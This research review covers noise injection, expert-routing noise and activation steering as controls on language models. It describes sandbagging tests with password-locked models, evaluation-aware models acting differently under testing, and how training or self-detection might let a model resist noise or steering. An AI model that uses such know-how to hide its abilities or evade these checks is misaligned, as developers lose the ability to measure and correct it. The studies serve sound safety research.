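Random noise favours no behaviour and enough of it damages them all, so it is not an obvious way to control a model. Some researchers use it to test whether a model is hiding what it can do. Developers test for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a model could undermine these tests by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

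The idea of using noise to detect sandbagging comes from Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They added Gaussian noise to models' weights and measured how accuracy changed. Noise usually makes an ordinary model less accurate. A sandbagging model has to work out the answer and then avoid giving it, so its accuracy rises if noise disrupts the second step more than the first. The researchers found that noise could considerably improve models they had prompted or fine-tuned to underperform, and they built a classifier that uses this effect to identify sandbagging.

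The usual measure is the improvement ratio, the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise:

$$\xi = \frac{\text{best accuracy with noise}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}$$

A high ratio can be misleading on multiple-choice tests. If a model avoids the right answer so often that it scores 10 per cent on questions with four options, noise that destroys all its knowledge will raise its score to about 25 per cent by chance. The ratio would be about 2.5, although the noisy model would have shown no ability.

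Chance also raises the ratio because the numerator is the highest of several scores. Suppose a model has no hidden ability and its true accuracy is 50 per cent with or without noise. A tester runs 100 questions under each of 20 combinations of noise level and random seed. Each score will typically be off by about 5 points, and the best of the 20 will be around 59 per cent, which gives a ratio of nearly 1.2.

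### The auditing game

The UK's AI Security Institute, with colleagues from FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. The red team had trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, from Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the input contained a kind of password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three models were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

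In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and it classified two correctly.

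The most useful method was to train a model on a single correct example of a task. This restored the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, but it also improved some honest ones:

| Model and task | Normal score | With password | After training on one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar, hacking challenges | 31% | 58% | 59% |
| Oak, hacking challenges | 28% | 41% | 64% |
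| Baobab (honest), science questions | 55% | – | 65% |
| Baobab (honest), noughts and crosses | 28% | – | 98% |

The blue team didn't use noise during the game. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, so the result is weaker evidence of what an investigator could achieve. They also changed the method slightly by adding the noise to small add-on sets of weights called low-rank adapters. They first checked that this version reproduced the earlier results on models instructed to underperform, where the ratio was typically about 2.

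The effect was much smaller on Cedar and Oak. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but results varied so much from task to task that an investigator could infer little from a single ratio. Taking the best of many runs may also have raised both averages.

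Taylor and colleagues then compared each ratio with how far the model fell short of the original Llama 3.3 70B on the same task. The two had a correlation of 0.74, and the relationship was nearly the same whether or not the model had received its password. Oak's results show why. Oak scored 80 per cent on the reasoning puzzles both with and without the password, while the original model scored 88 per cent. The red team hadn't meant Oak to underperform on these puzzles, and the shortfall was evidently a side effect of its training, but noise still raised its score.

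The method therefore detects underperformance in general, whether deliberate or not. A positive result is weak evidence of sandbagging, but it may still reveal that a test score is too low, which is often what a developer most needs to know. Unlike the training method, it doesn't require a worked example for the model to copy, but it does require many runs, which takes a lot of compute for long tasks. A small rise in the score also would not show how much more ability remains hidden.

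Cedar and Oak may also differ from a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. The red team directly trained both models to underperform, so neither had to reason about when to do it. Noise might disrupt a longer chain of deliberate reasoning more easily, which would fit its larger effect on models that were only instructed to underperform. A model that recognised the noise might also guess that it was being tested and try another way to hide its ability, but no model in these experiments had the chance to do so.

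### Training with noise

Training can make a network much less sensitive to noise, for example by spreading a signal over several activations. Suppose a decision depends on whether an activation is positive. If the activation is normally 1 and the noise has σ = 1, the noise will reverse the decision about 16 per cent of the time. If training spreads the signal over nine activations and the network averages them, the noise in the average shrinks to a third and reverses the decision only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Making the signal larger has a similar effect.

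The resulting network is insensitive to noise rather than compensating for it, because the arrangement that protects it is always in place.

Most of the evidence comes from work on analog chips, which compute with physical quantities such as electrical current. These chips can save energy, but they introduce small random errors into the weights and activations. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes training with added Gaussian noise as an established way to reduce the effect of these errors. In *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025), image-recognition networks became significantly more robust when they were trained with the same noise they would be exposed to in use.

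Transformers, the type of network behind language models, benefit too. *ABNAT* (2026) notes that errors in attention build up from layer to layer, and that a network trained only on its final answers can answer correctly even when its attention is distorted. Its method therefore also trains the noisy network to preserve its attention patterns. Accuracy under noise was up to 11.28 percentage points higher than with earlier noise-training methods, and deviation in attention fell by up to 85.77 per cent.

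Developers can offset noise without retraining the whole network. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) keeps the noisy weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights to compensate. Training them requires only the noise's statistical profile, not the exact error in each weight. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, use a related approach on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and report consistently better predictions on new text across several noisy settings.

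*Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) reports that networks trained with noise often lose their protection against it when the noise in use differs from the training noise in strength, statistical shape or how it changes over time. An operator who can vary the noise therefore has an advantage over a model trained on one fixed type, though training on a wider range of noise could reduce that advantage.

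This affects the use of noise to test for hidden ability. If a developer trained a sandbagging model under noise, training might protect its habit of underperforming along with its other behavior, and adding noise would then no longer raise its score. The red team didn't try this with Cedar or Oak. Developers who test a model made for noisy hardware should be careful about treating an unchanged score as a sign of honesty, and should repeat the test with types of noise not used in training.

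## Noise in expert routing

An operator can also add noise to just the step that decides which parts of the network process a token. This works only in mixture-of-experts models, but most leading open models now have that design. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, was a mixture-of-experts model.

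### From router scores to an output

In an ordinary network, every token passes through the same feed-forward block in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with many parallel blocks, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model used in several of the studies below, has 48 such layers. Each layer has 128 experts and uses 8 per token.

The router multiplies the token's activations x by a matrix of learned weights, which gives a score s for each expert. It keeps the set S of the k experts with the highest scores and ignores the others. Softmax turns the scores in S into weights g, and the layer's output y is the weighted sum of what those experts produce:

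$$g_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(s_j)}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1.5, 1 and −1, and k is 2. The router keeps the first two and gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If their outputs were single numbers, 10 and 4, the layer would produce 7.7.

Now suppose that noise lowers the second score to 1.2 and raises the third to 1.3, so the third expert replaces the second. If its output is 8, the layer produces 9.3. The scores changed only slightly, but the output jumped because a different sub-network computed part of it.

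### Two ways to randomise the choice

The operator can add a random number to each score before the router picks the top k, or divide the scores by a router temperature, apply softmax to all of them, and draw k different experts at random in proportion to the results. In the four-expert example, the third expert is one of the two drawn 44 per cent of the time at a router temperature of 1 and 16 per cent of the time at 0.3. As the temperature approaches zero, the draw becomes the ordinary top-k choice.

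If the operator draws the noise from a Gumbel distribution and multiplies it by the router temperature, the first method gives exactly the same probabilities as the second. The vLLM sampler chooses tokens this way.

A small amount of noise per layer can change the route of nearly every token. As an illustration, suppose the last expert to make the top k leads the next one by 0.5, and each score receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √2, or about 0.35, and the experts swap places with probability

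$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.5}{0.25\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.08$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Over 48 such layers, the chance of at least one swap is 1 − 0.92⁴⁸, or about 98 per cent. Halving the noise brings the chance of a swap in one layer down to 0.2 per cent and the chance over 48 layers to about 11 per cent.

The lead varies across real layers, and more than two experts can have scores near the cutoff for selection. A swap may also have little effect, because the last expert chosen has the smallest weight.

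### What the noise costs

In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li (2025) measured how easily routes change in a 3-billion-parameter model from IBM's Granite family. Li added Gaussian noise to the vectors entering each mixture-of-experts layer and compared the experts chosen with and without it. The overlap score is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of eight that share six score 0.6. Routes became noticeably less stable once the noise's standard deviation reached 0.5 per cent of the average vector's length. The first two layers and the last four were among the least stable.

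Li concludes that routing is brittle, but the noise was larger than it sounds because it was applied to every component of the vector separately. In a vector with 1,000 components, noise with a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the vector's length adds up to a disturbance about a third as long as the vector. The result still suggests that noise in the activations, the subject of the previous section, can also reroute tokens.

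In a second experiment, Li drew experts at random in one layer at a time. Doing this in either of the first two layers reduced accuracy significantly. In most of the later layers, a router temperature of 0.3 left accuracy about the same and improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that is 90 per cent confident on average but right 70 per cent of the time has a calibration error of about 0.2.

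Li and Wicker later compared three models on a set of multiple-choice science questions, using one fixed router temperature:

| Model | Accuracy, usual routing | Accuracy, random routing | Calibration error, usual | Calibration error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 74.6% | 71.6% | 0.252 | 0.107 |
| Qwen | 80.4% | 81.7% | 0.127 | 0.102 |
| DeepSeek | 80.2% | 80.8% | 0.168 | 0.146 |

Random routing lowered Granite's accuracy by three points but didn't lower that of the other two models. The better calibration doesn't show that the random routes were better, because all three models were overconfident and many kinds of randomness would lower an overconfident model's confidence.

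These tests needed only one short answer per question. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied longer outputs in *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning*. They added Gaussian noise to the router scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that it worked much like a higher sampling temperature. The model's usual first choice of token fell in rank, and repeated answers to the same question became more varied. Some noise settings at a sampling temperature of 1.0 gave about the same mix of accuracy and variety as a temperature of 1.1 with no noise. Often, though, adding noise reduced accuracy more than raising the temperature did for the same gain in variety.

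An operator who only wants more varied output should therefore use temperature. Routing noise has one theoretical advantage as a control, which is that rescaling the final logits cannot restore the expert the router would have chosen.

He and colleagues found a way to limit the damage from noise, which they used to generate varied practice answers for reinforcement learning. They kept each token's four best experts and applied noise only when choosing the other four from the next sixteen candidates, so even strong noise could not send a token to an expert outside its top twenty. Models trained this way averaged up to 42.1 per cent on mathematics tests, against 39.7 per cent for a comparable method without noise. When the noise could displace any expert, the average fell to nearly 32 per cent at a strength that did little harm when the top four were protected.

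*Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with much stronger interference, which gives an idea of the worst case. Researchers shuffled the router's scores among the experts in versions of OLMoE, a small open model with 16 layers. Restoring the original routes raised accuracy on science questions by 12.5 to 14.8 percentage points when they had shuffled the scores in 4 layers, and by 26.6 to 32.8 points when they had shuffled them in all 16.

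Losing experts in a single layer does far less harm. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), researchers removed up to seven of the eight active experts in one layer of OLMoE, starting with those with the largest weights. Even with seven removed, the median increase in loss (the negative log probability of the correct next token) stayed below 0.02 nats in every layer tested. An increase of 0.02 nats lowers the token's probability by about 2 per cent, for example from 0.50 to 0.49. The average increase was larger, especially in the last layer, where it reached 0.43 nats because loss rose sharply on a minority of tokens.

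### Uncertain tokens

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why changing the route has such uneven effects. The researchers took Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and reran the model's last layer with 32 alternative routes for each token. Each alternative used eight experts drawn at random from the router's top 32. The researchers compared the probability that each route gave to the token in the solution, and grouped the tokens by their average probability under the alternatives: above 90 per cent, between 50 and 90, and 50 or below.

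| Type of token | Share of tokens | Probability, usual route | Probability, best route | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.2 |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 11.0 |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 |

For nearly four-fifths of the tokens, the route made little difference. For fragile tokens, the usual route was the best of the 33 routes only 0.8 per cent of the time, less often than a random pick would be. Three other open models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 11.8 to 24.9 points on fragile tokens.

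Yoon and colleagues trace this to how developers train routers. The training loss depends only on the experts that ran, so the router gets no information about whether an unused expert would have done better on that token. To test this explanation, they retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001 per cent of the parameters, to prefer the better routes, and results on competition mathematics improved slightly.

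Despite this gap, adding noise on fragile tokens would make the result less predictable without making it better on average. The researchers found the best route by trying all 33 and comparing them on a token they already knew. An operator who adds noise gets one route at random, and the usual route gave the known token a probability close to the average of the alternatives.

Routing noise therefore shares a weakness with temperature as a safety control, because it probably changes little when the model is nearly certain to refuse or nearly certain to answer a request it should refuse. However, Yoon and colleagues changed only one layer at a time, and the effects of noise in all 48 layers could accumulate.

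### Training for tolerance of misrouting

Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, tried to make models less sensitive to bad routes. In normal training, the experts that the router seldom selects for a given kind of input receive little training on it, so occasionally sending that input to them by mistake can harm the model's output. The method keeps a running estimate of how much of the model's loss is associated with each expert in each layer, then gives the high-loss experts more weight in training without changing the rule for choosing experts.

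To test the result, they forced each token through experts from the middle of the router's ranking instead of the top:

| Training | Loss, normal routing | Loss, forced misrouting | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.187 | 7.249 | 4.062 |
| With the new method | 3.182 | 7.071 | 3.889 |

The increase was 4.3 per cent smaller with the new method. That is a form of insensitivity, because the experts are slightly better all the time. The effect is also small, since the loss still more than doubled, which means that the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 4 per cent to less than a tenth of 1 per cent. Middle-ranked experts are a harsh test, though, and the noise in the swap illustration would mostly exchange experts with nearly equal scores. Teng and colleagues didn't measure how well their models tolerate such swaps.

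Li and Wicker got a larger effect by fine-tuning routers to account for uncertainty in their scores. With the strongest noise they added to the input, the overlap score between the sets of experts chosen before and after the noise was 0.53 for an ordinary Qwen router and 0.61 for the fine-tuned versions.

Training could also lead a network to cancel routing noise, much as training at a fixed temperature might lead it to sharpen its logits. If the noise has a fixed strength, the router only has to spread its scores further apart. In the swap illustration, doubling the lead from 0.5 to 1 reduces the chance of a swap from 8 per cent to 0.2 per cent. None of these studies tested for this directly. The closest evidence comes from one of Li and Wicker's methods, in which a small network sets the router temperature for each token. They report that the learned temperature can collapse unless they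 initialise the network carefully, even though their training objective includes a term that rewards higher temperatures. The collapse may well occur because training favours removing the randomness.

An operator could respond by scaling the noise to the spread of the router's scores, so a router that spread its scores further apart would receive stronger noise. A method from He and colleagues already does this for a different reason. It adds more noise when the router strongly favours a few experts and less when its scores are close together.

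### Choosing experts by behaviour

Random noise affects all experts alike. An operator can instead find which experts are active during a particular behaviour and force the router to use or avoid them. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this method called SteerMoE.

They start with pairs of inputs that differ in the behaviour of interest. To study faithfulness, meaning whether a model answers from a document it has been given, they ask the same question with and without the document. For each expert they calculate

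$$\Delta = p_1 - p_2$$

where p₁ is the share of the question's tokens that use the expert when the document is present, and p₂ is the share when it is absent. An expert that handles 30 per cent of the tokens with the document and 10 per cent without it has a Δ of 0.2. To make the model more faithful, the software raises the scores of the experts with the most positive Δ just above the highest score in their layer. It also pushes those with the most negative Δ just below the lowest.

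In one example, a document falsely states that Google developed the iPod. Qwen3 normally answers "Apple", which it learned in training, but with steering it answers "Google". The steered answer is right if the task is to report what the document says, but wrong if the user wants to know who developed the iPod.

Across six models, SteerMoE raised faithfulness by up to 27 percentage points and the share of safe responses to harmful requests by up to 20. Results on an ordinary reading test barely changed, and the models still complied with all 100 harmless requests in a test set. The safety gains were uneven, partly because some models were already close to 100 per cent on most tests. On prompts designed to get round its safety training, Qwen3-30B-A3B's share of safe responses rose from 7 per cent to 27, so most of its responses were still unsafe. The same method can also make a model less safe.

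SteerMoE acts on the same scores as routing noise, but it is a content intervention because the operator picks experts for what they are associated with. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) directly compares blocking chosen experts with blocking random ones. Blocking one expert linked to words about time lowered the probability of those words by 33.7 per cent, and blocking one linked to places lowered the probability of place words by 23.2 per cent. Blocking a random expert had no effect in either case, presumably because the router rarely sent the tokens to that expert. For two other categories, blocking the matching expert hardly changed the word probabilities, because the router seldom picked that expert for the test prompts.

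A router that learned to spread its scores further apart would be less affected by noise of a fixed strength. This would not help against SteerMoE, which places a promoted expert above the highest score, whatever that score is. The network could still resist SteerMoE in other ways, for instance if training changed what the promoted experts do.

An operator also can't assume that a few experts control whether a model refuses. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that in three open models, refusal is spread unevenly across the network, and its distribution doesn't match the pattern in routing statistics. Experts that are unusually active during refusals may therefore be only part of what makes a model refuse.

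### Whether later layers respond to a changed route

When a token is routed to different experts, the later layers receive different activations and could in principle correct the error. Rushing and Nanda discuss one reason to expect this, the hypothesis that each layer refines the prediction from earlier layers. But their experiments removed attention heads, and those in *The Hydra Effect* removed whole attention layers, so neither tested a change of experts.

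An experiment by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, comes closest to testing repair directly. They wanted to predict the effects of swapping experts. They gave two open models 24 multiple-choice questions and, at the last token of each question, replaced one active expert in two or three layers with a high-scoring unused one. They measured how much this changed the logit gap between the reference answer and its strongest rival. Then they repeated each swap with the later layers fixed to their original choice of experts.

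| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps after which a later layer chose different experts | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Average effect with later choices free, in logits | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Average effect with later choices frozen, in logits | 0.098 | 0.372 |
| Average difference between the two, swap by swap | 0.058 | 0.123 |

Later layers nearly always responded to the change, but their new choices of experts didn't repair the damage on average. Freezing those layers' choices made the effect 7 to 9 per cent smaller. If the new choices had been compensating, freezing would have made the effect larger, as it did when researchers froze the backup attention heads in GPT-2 small.

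In Qwen3.6, freezing the later choices typically changed the effect of a swap by more than half of the average effect (last row of the table). Since the overall average barely moved, the new choices must have reduced the effect of some swaps and increased that of others. That looks more like a disturbance spreading through the network than organised repair. However, Xu and colleagues froze only the choice of experts. The experts' weights, the attention heads and everything else could still adjust in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't rule out repair by those routes.

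Comparisons between early and late layers are harder to interpret. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, the gap on fragile tokens was 11.4 points for the first layer, 12.8 for a middle one and 20.4 for the last. They note that no later routing can correct an error in the last layer. But a change there also feeds directly into the logits, so it could have a larger effect even if later layers never corrected earlier errors. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) describes the opposite tendency, in which successive layers amplify a small disturbance from an early one. Li's finding that random routing did the most harm in the first two layers fits amplification better.

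None of these studies tested whether a model can detect that its routing has changed, and related work offers only indirect evidence that it might. Fornasiere and colleagues found that models can locate random noise in their activations, and a changed route also alters activations. But a changed route may be harder to detect than noise, which can push activations away from anything the network normally produces. The substituted expert is a trained part of the network, often one the router nearly chose, so its output may resemble what later layers usually receive.

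Researchers could study the effect of noise in expert routing by repeating the LawZero experiment with random routing in place of activation noise. They could compare the results with those for activation noise that changes the layer's output by the same amount, to separate the effect of an unusual route from that of a larger disturbance.

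## Steering activations toward particular content

Forcing a model to use certain experts pushes it indirectly toward particular content. Activation steering is more direct because it adds a vector representing the content to the model's activations. Steering is therefore the natural comparison for the global settings. If the inference from neuromodulation theory is right, models should resist steering better than they resist temperature or noise.

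### Building and adding a vector

To build a steering vector, researchers usually run the network on two groups of texts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest answers. They average the activations at one layer for each group and subtract one average from the other. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) calls this the standard recipe. The software then adds the vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations h at that layer:

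$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{positive}} - \bar{h}_{\text{negative}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose a layer has only three activations, which average (3, 1, 5) on honest answers and (3, 2, 1) on dishonest ones. The vector is the difference, (0, −1, 4). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 changes activations of (2, 2, 2) to (2, 1.5, 4).

Researchers can also get vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, and many respond to a recognisable subject, such as cooking terms.

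Steering may add the same vector at every token, just as temperature applies to every token. It still counts as a content intervention because the vector's direction comes from a difference in meaning. A random vector of the same length would disturb the activations just as much but wouldn't represent any particular content.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that a steering vector that works on some inputs can fail on others or have the opposite effect. When steering fails, the vector may have been poor, so failure alone doesn't show that the model resisted.

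Developers already use steering in safety tests because models sometimes recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to behave differently under evaluation, then used a steering vector to make it act as if it were in ordinary use. Anthropic suppressed representations linked to recognising a test when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's system card, quoted in *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*. The post points out that if a model detects such an intervention, testers can't tell whether its behaviour changed for that reason.

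Anthropic also planned to use steering as a safeguard in deployment. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company announced in June 2026 that it would steer the model in a narrow set of cases, without telling the user, to avoid helping with frontier model development. After strong criticism, it changed the policy within 48 hours, and flagged requests now go visibly to an older model. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that a previous version described the initial safeguards.

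### Returning to the question

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked for resistance directly in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five open models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them toward an unrelated topic. They applied the steering vector throughout each answer and set its strength separately for each topic, so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100. Weaker steering had little effect, and much stronger steering produced gibberish. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the answers and marked each point where a model explicitly started again.

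In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics, so the steering still had some effect.

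When steered, Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4 per cent of its answers. Its last attempt was better than its first in about half of these, so it recovered successfully in 3.8 per cent of all its answers. The four smaller models did so in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, no model started again in any of 7,892 answers.

The researchers then switched off 26 features that distinguished on-topic from off-topic answers. In a separate test, they told the model to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself going off-topic.

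| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Started again | Started again and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 chosen features off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features off | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Told to monitor itself | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Switching off the chosen features cut the rate of restarts by 25 per cent, while switching off random ones had no such effect. The chosen features evidently contribute to recovery, but most of it remained without them. About half were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so they don't form a simple detector for off-topic text. The instruction quadrupled the rate of restarts but didn't make them more successful.

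The model recovered in only 3.8 per cent of its answers, and steering usually worked. Some of the other answers never went off-topic, but there can't have been many, since first attempts averaged only 26 out of 100. McKenzie and colleagues say that answers tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. If the first kind scored 90 and the second 0, an average of 26 would mean that about 71 per cent derailed and that the model recovered from only about one in twenty of those.

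The count also leaves out any model that drifted back to the question without announcing it. The researchers tried to measure these recoveries with a second judge, but a human rater often disagreed with its high scores, so they didn't rely on it. They also can't say whether Llama-3.3-70B did better because of its size, architecture or training.

### What triggers a restart

A steered model could restart its answer because something in its activations responds to the steering vector, or because the paragraph it has just written is off topic. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave the openings of steered answers to the same model with steering off, as if it had written them. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of its answers to the same questions,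 and only about half of those restarts improved the answer.

The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes recovery less likely. The model can compensate for the text without detecting what caused it.

Staying on topic after a restart is harder to explain, because the vector is still steering the model off topic. The researchers used a simpler relevance score to compare three kinds of text written under steering. Answers with no help averaged 8.7, continuations of an on-topic opening that the model had written without steering averaged 30.4, and text that followed the model's own restarts averaged 54.5.

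An on-topic opening thus accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some internal response to the vector. It may also partly reflect how the researchers chose the 447 episodes for this comparison. They counted an episode as a recovery only if the answer improved, but applied no such test to the continuations from an unsteered opening.

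Training a model to restart its answer is easier than training it to recover. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. They didn't steer the model during this training, so it had no chance to learn to counteract a steering vector.

### Reporting an injected concept

In other experiments, researchers ask a model directly whether someone has altered its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. To make the vector for the thought "bread", Lindsey took the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words.

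With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In the successful cases, Claude reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own text, as Llama-3.3-70B could have when it restarted.

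Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts much less often when Lindsey didn't mention injections and only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept. Random vectors were also harder to detect than concept vectors. Even when they were longer than concept vectors needed to be, they led to a successful report in only 9 of 100 trials.

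Another experiment may help explain why steering suppresses restarts. Lindsey forced Claude to answer with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude normally replied that the word was an accident, but it more often accepted the word as intended if Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the forced word. Steering might similarly make off-topic text seem intended to the model writing it.

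Lederman and Mahowald repeated the detection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 4 to 54 per cent of injections but named the right concept only 1 to 14 per cent of the time. Neither model gave a false alarm in 30 to 50 runs without an injection. "Apple" made up 75 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

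If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Their controls also show that a "yes" can be unreliable. At one setting, the injection led Qwen to say 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a general tendency to say yes can't explain the whole result.

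Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found some evidence that models have access to the content of concepts injected into their activations. They injected one of nine concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and measured how much information its answers gave about which concept it was. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. The answers gave 0.61 bits, and 1.05 after the model had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. But steering toward a concept makes a model more likely to mention it whether or not the model recognizes it, and Lederman and Mahowald object that the experiment doesn't clearly separate this effect from recognition.

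The same document raised the detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent and the false-alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points. By default, the model's last few layers weakened a detection signal present in earlier layers.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traced a similar effect in Gemma 3 27B. Some features just after the injection respond to it and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer no. When the researchers removed the activation direction associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model that denies any interference may therefore have detected it internally.

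### Whether detection is introspection

Singh and colleagues accept that models sometimes detect injections but doubt that this is introspection, for which they set two conditions. The first is privileged access, which the injection experiments meet because the model can't infer the answer from the text. The second is that the model must represent something about its own representations, for example that its normal state has been altered. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations' length passes a threshold would report correctly without meeting the second condition.

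A model that monitors its internal state should distinguish an injection from a prompt that only pushes it toward a concept. When asked to choose among three answers (altered text, altered activations or neither), Llama-3.1-70B did little better than chance and chose altered activations too often. Qwen-3-32B strongly preferred "neither". Singh and colleagues conclude that the models respond to anything irregular. They don't claim that models lack introspection altogether, and they think developers could probably train models to tell the two cases apart.

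Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, interpret such results differently. They count a model's detection of an anomaly as introspective access if its report depends on the internal change, doesn't come from the text, and isn't just the change turned directly into words.

In their test, the prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers add a concept vector to one of them or to none. The model's first token must be the label of the token with the added vector, or "none" if there isn't one. On average, three open models found the right position 44 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the positions. These figures are for concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well.

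The models failed when Zou and colleagues used random vectors of the same length. This does not contradict the LawZero experiments, where models could locate noise, because that noise disturbed many layers at once. But content seems to make a narrow disturbance easier to detect, which partly supports the idea that a change without content is harder to recognise.

The most recent review, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026), is sceptical. Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy", concluding that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are closed models, which only their developers can test in this way.

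For safety controls, this dispute matters less than whether a model can use the signal to compensate for steering. The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to detect steering did not compensate for it. The researchers attribute this to the detection signal producing a verbal report without feeding back into the computation in a way that counteracts the vector. The models also missed nearly all vectors that pointed in directions very different from those used in training, so an operator who wanted to avoid detection could choose such a vector.

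### A standard for noticing drift

In the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, the user's question stays in the model's input, so the model can compare its answer with the question and return to it without any information about the vector. For example, a paragraph about sitting and standing is plainly the wrong answer to a question about probability.

The researchers chose topics that made drift easy to see. They left out features that were already active in normal answers to a question. They also left out the more abstract half of the labelled features, such as one for rejecting a request diplomatically, and report that models "struggle to recognize abstract steering as abnormal". The 3.8 per cent therefore comes from favourable cases, and recovery from abstract steering is probably rarer.

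Steering for safety often targets an abstract trait, such as honesty. An answer steered toward honesty can stay on topic throughout, so the model has no need to start again to address the question. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering restored good behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B after malicious system prompts had made them dishonest or dismissive. The same Llama model sometimes recovered from off-topic steering, so its ability to recover evidently doesn't defeat steering in general.

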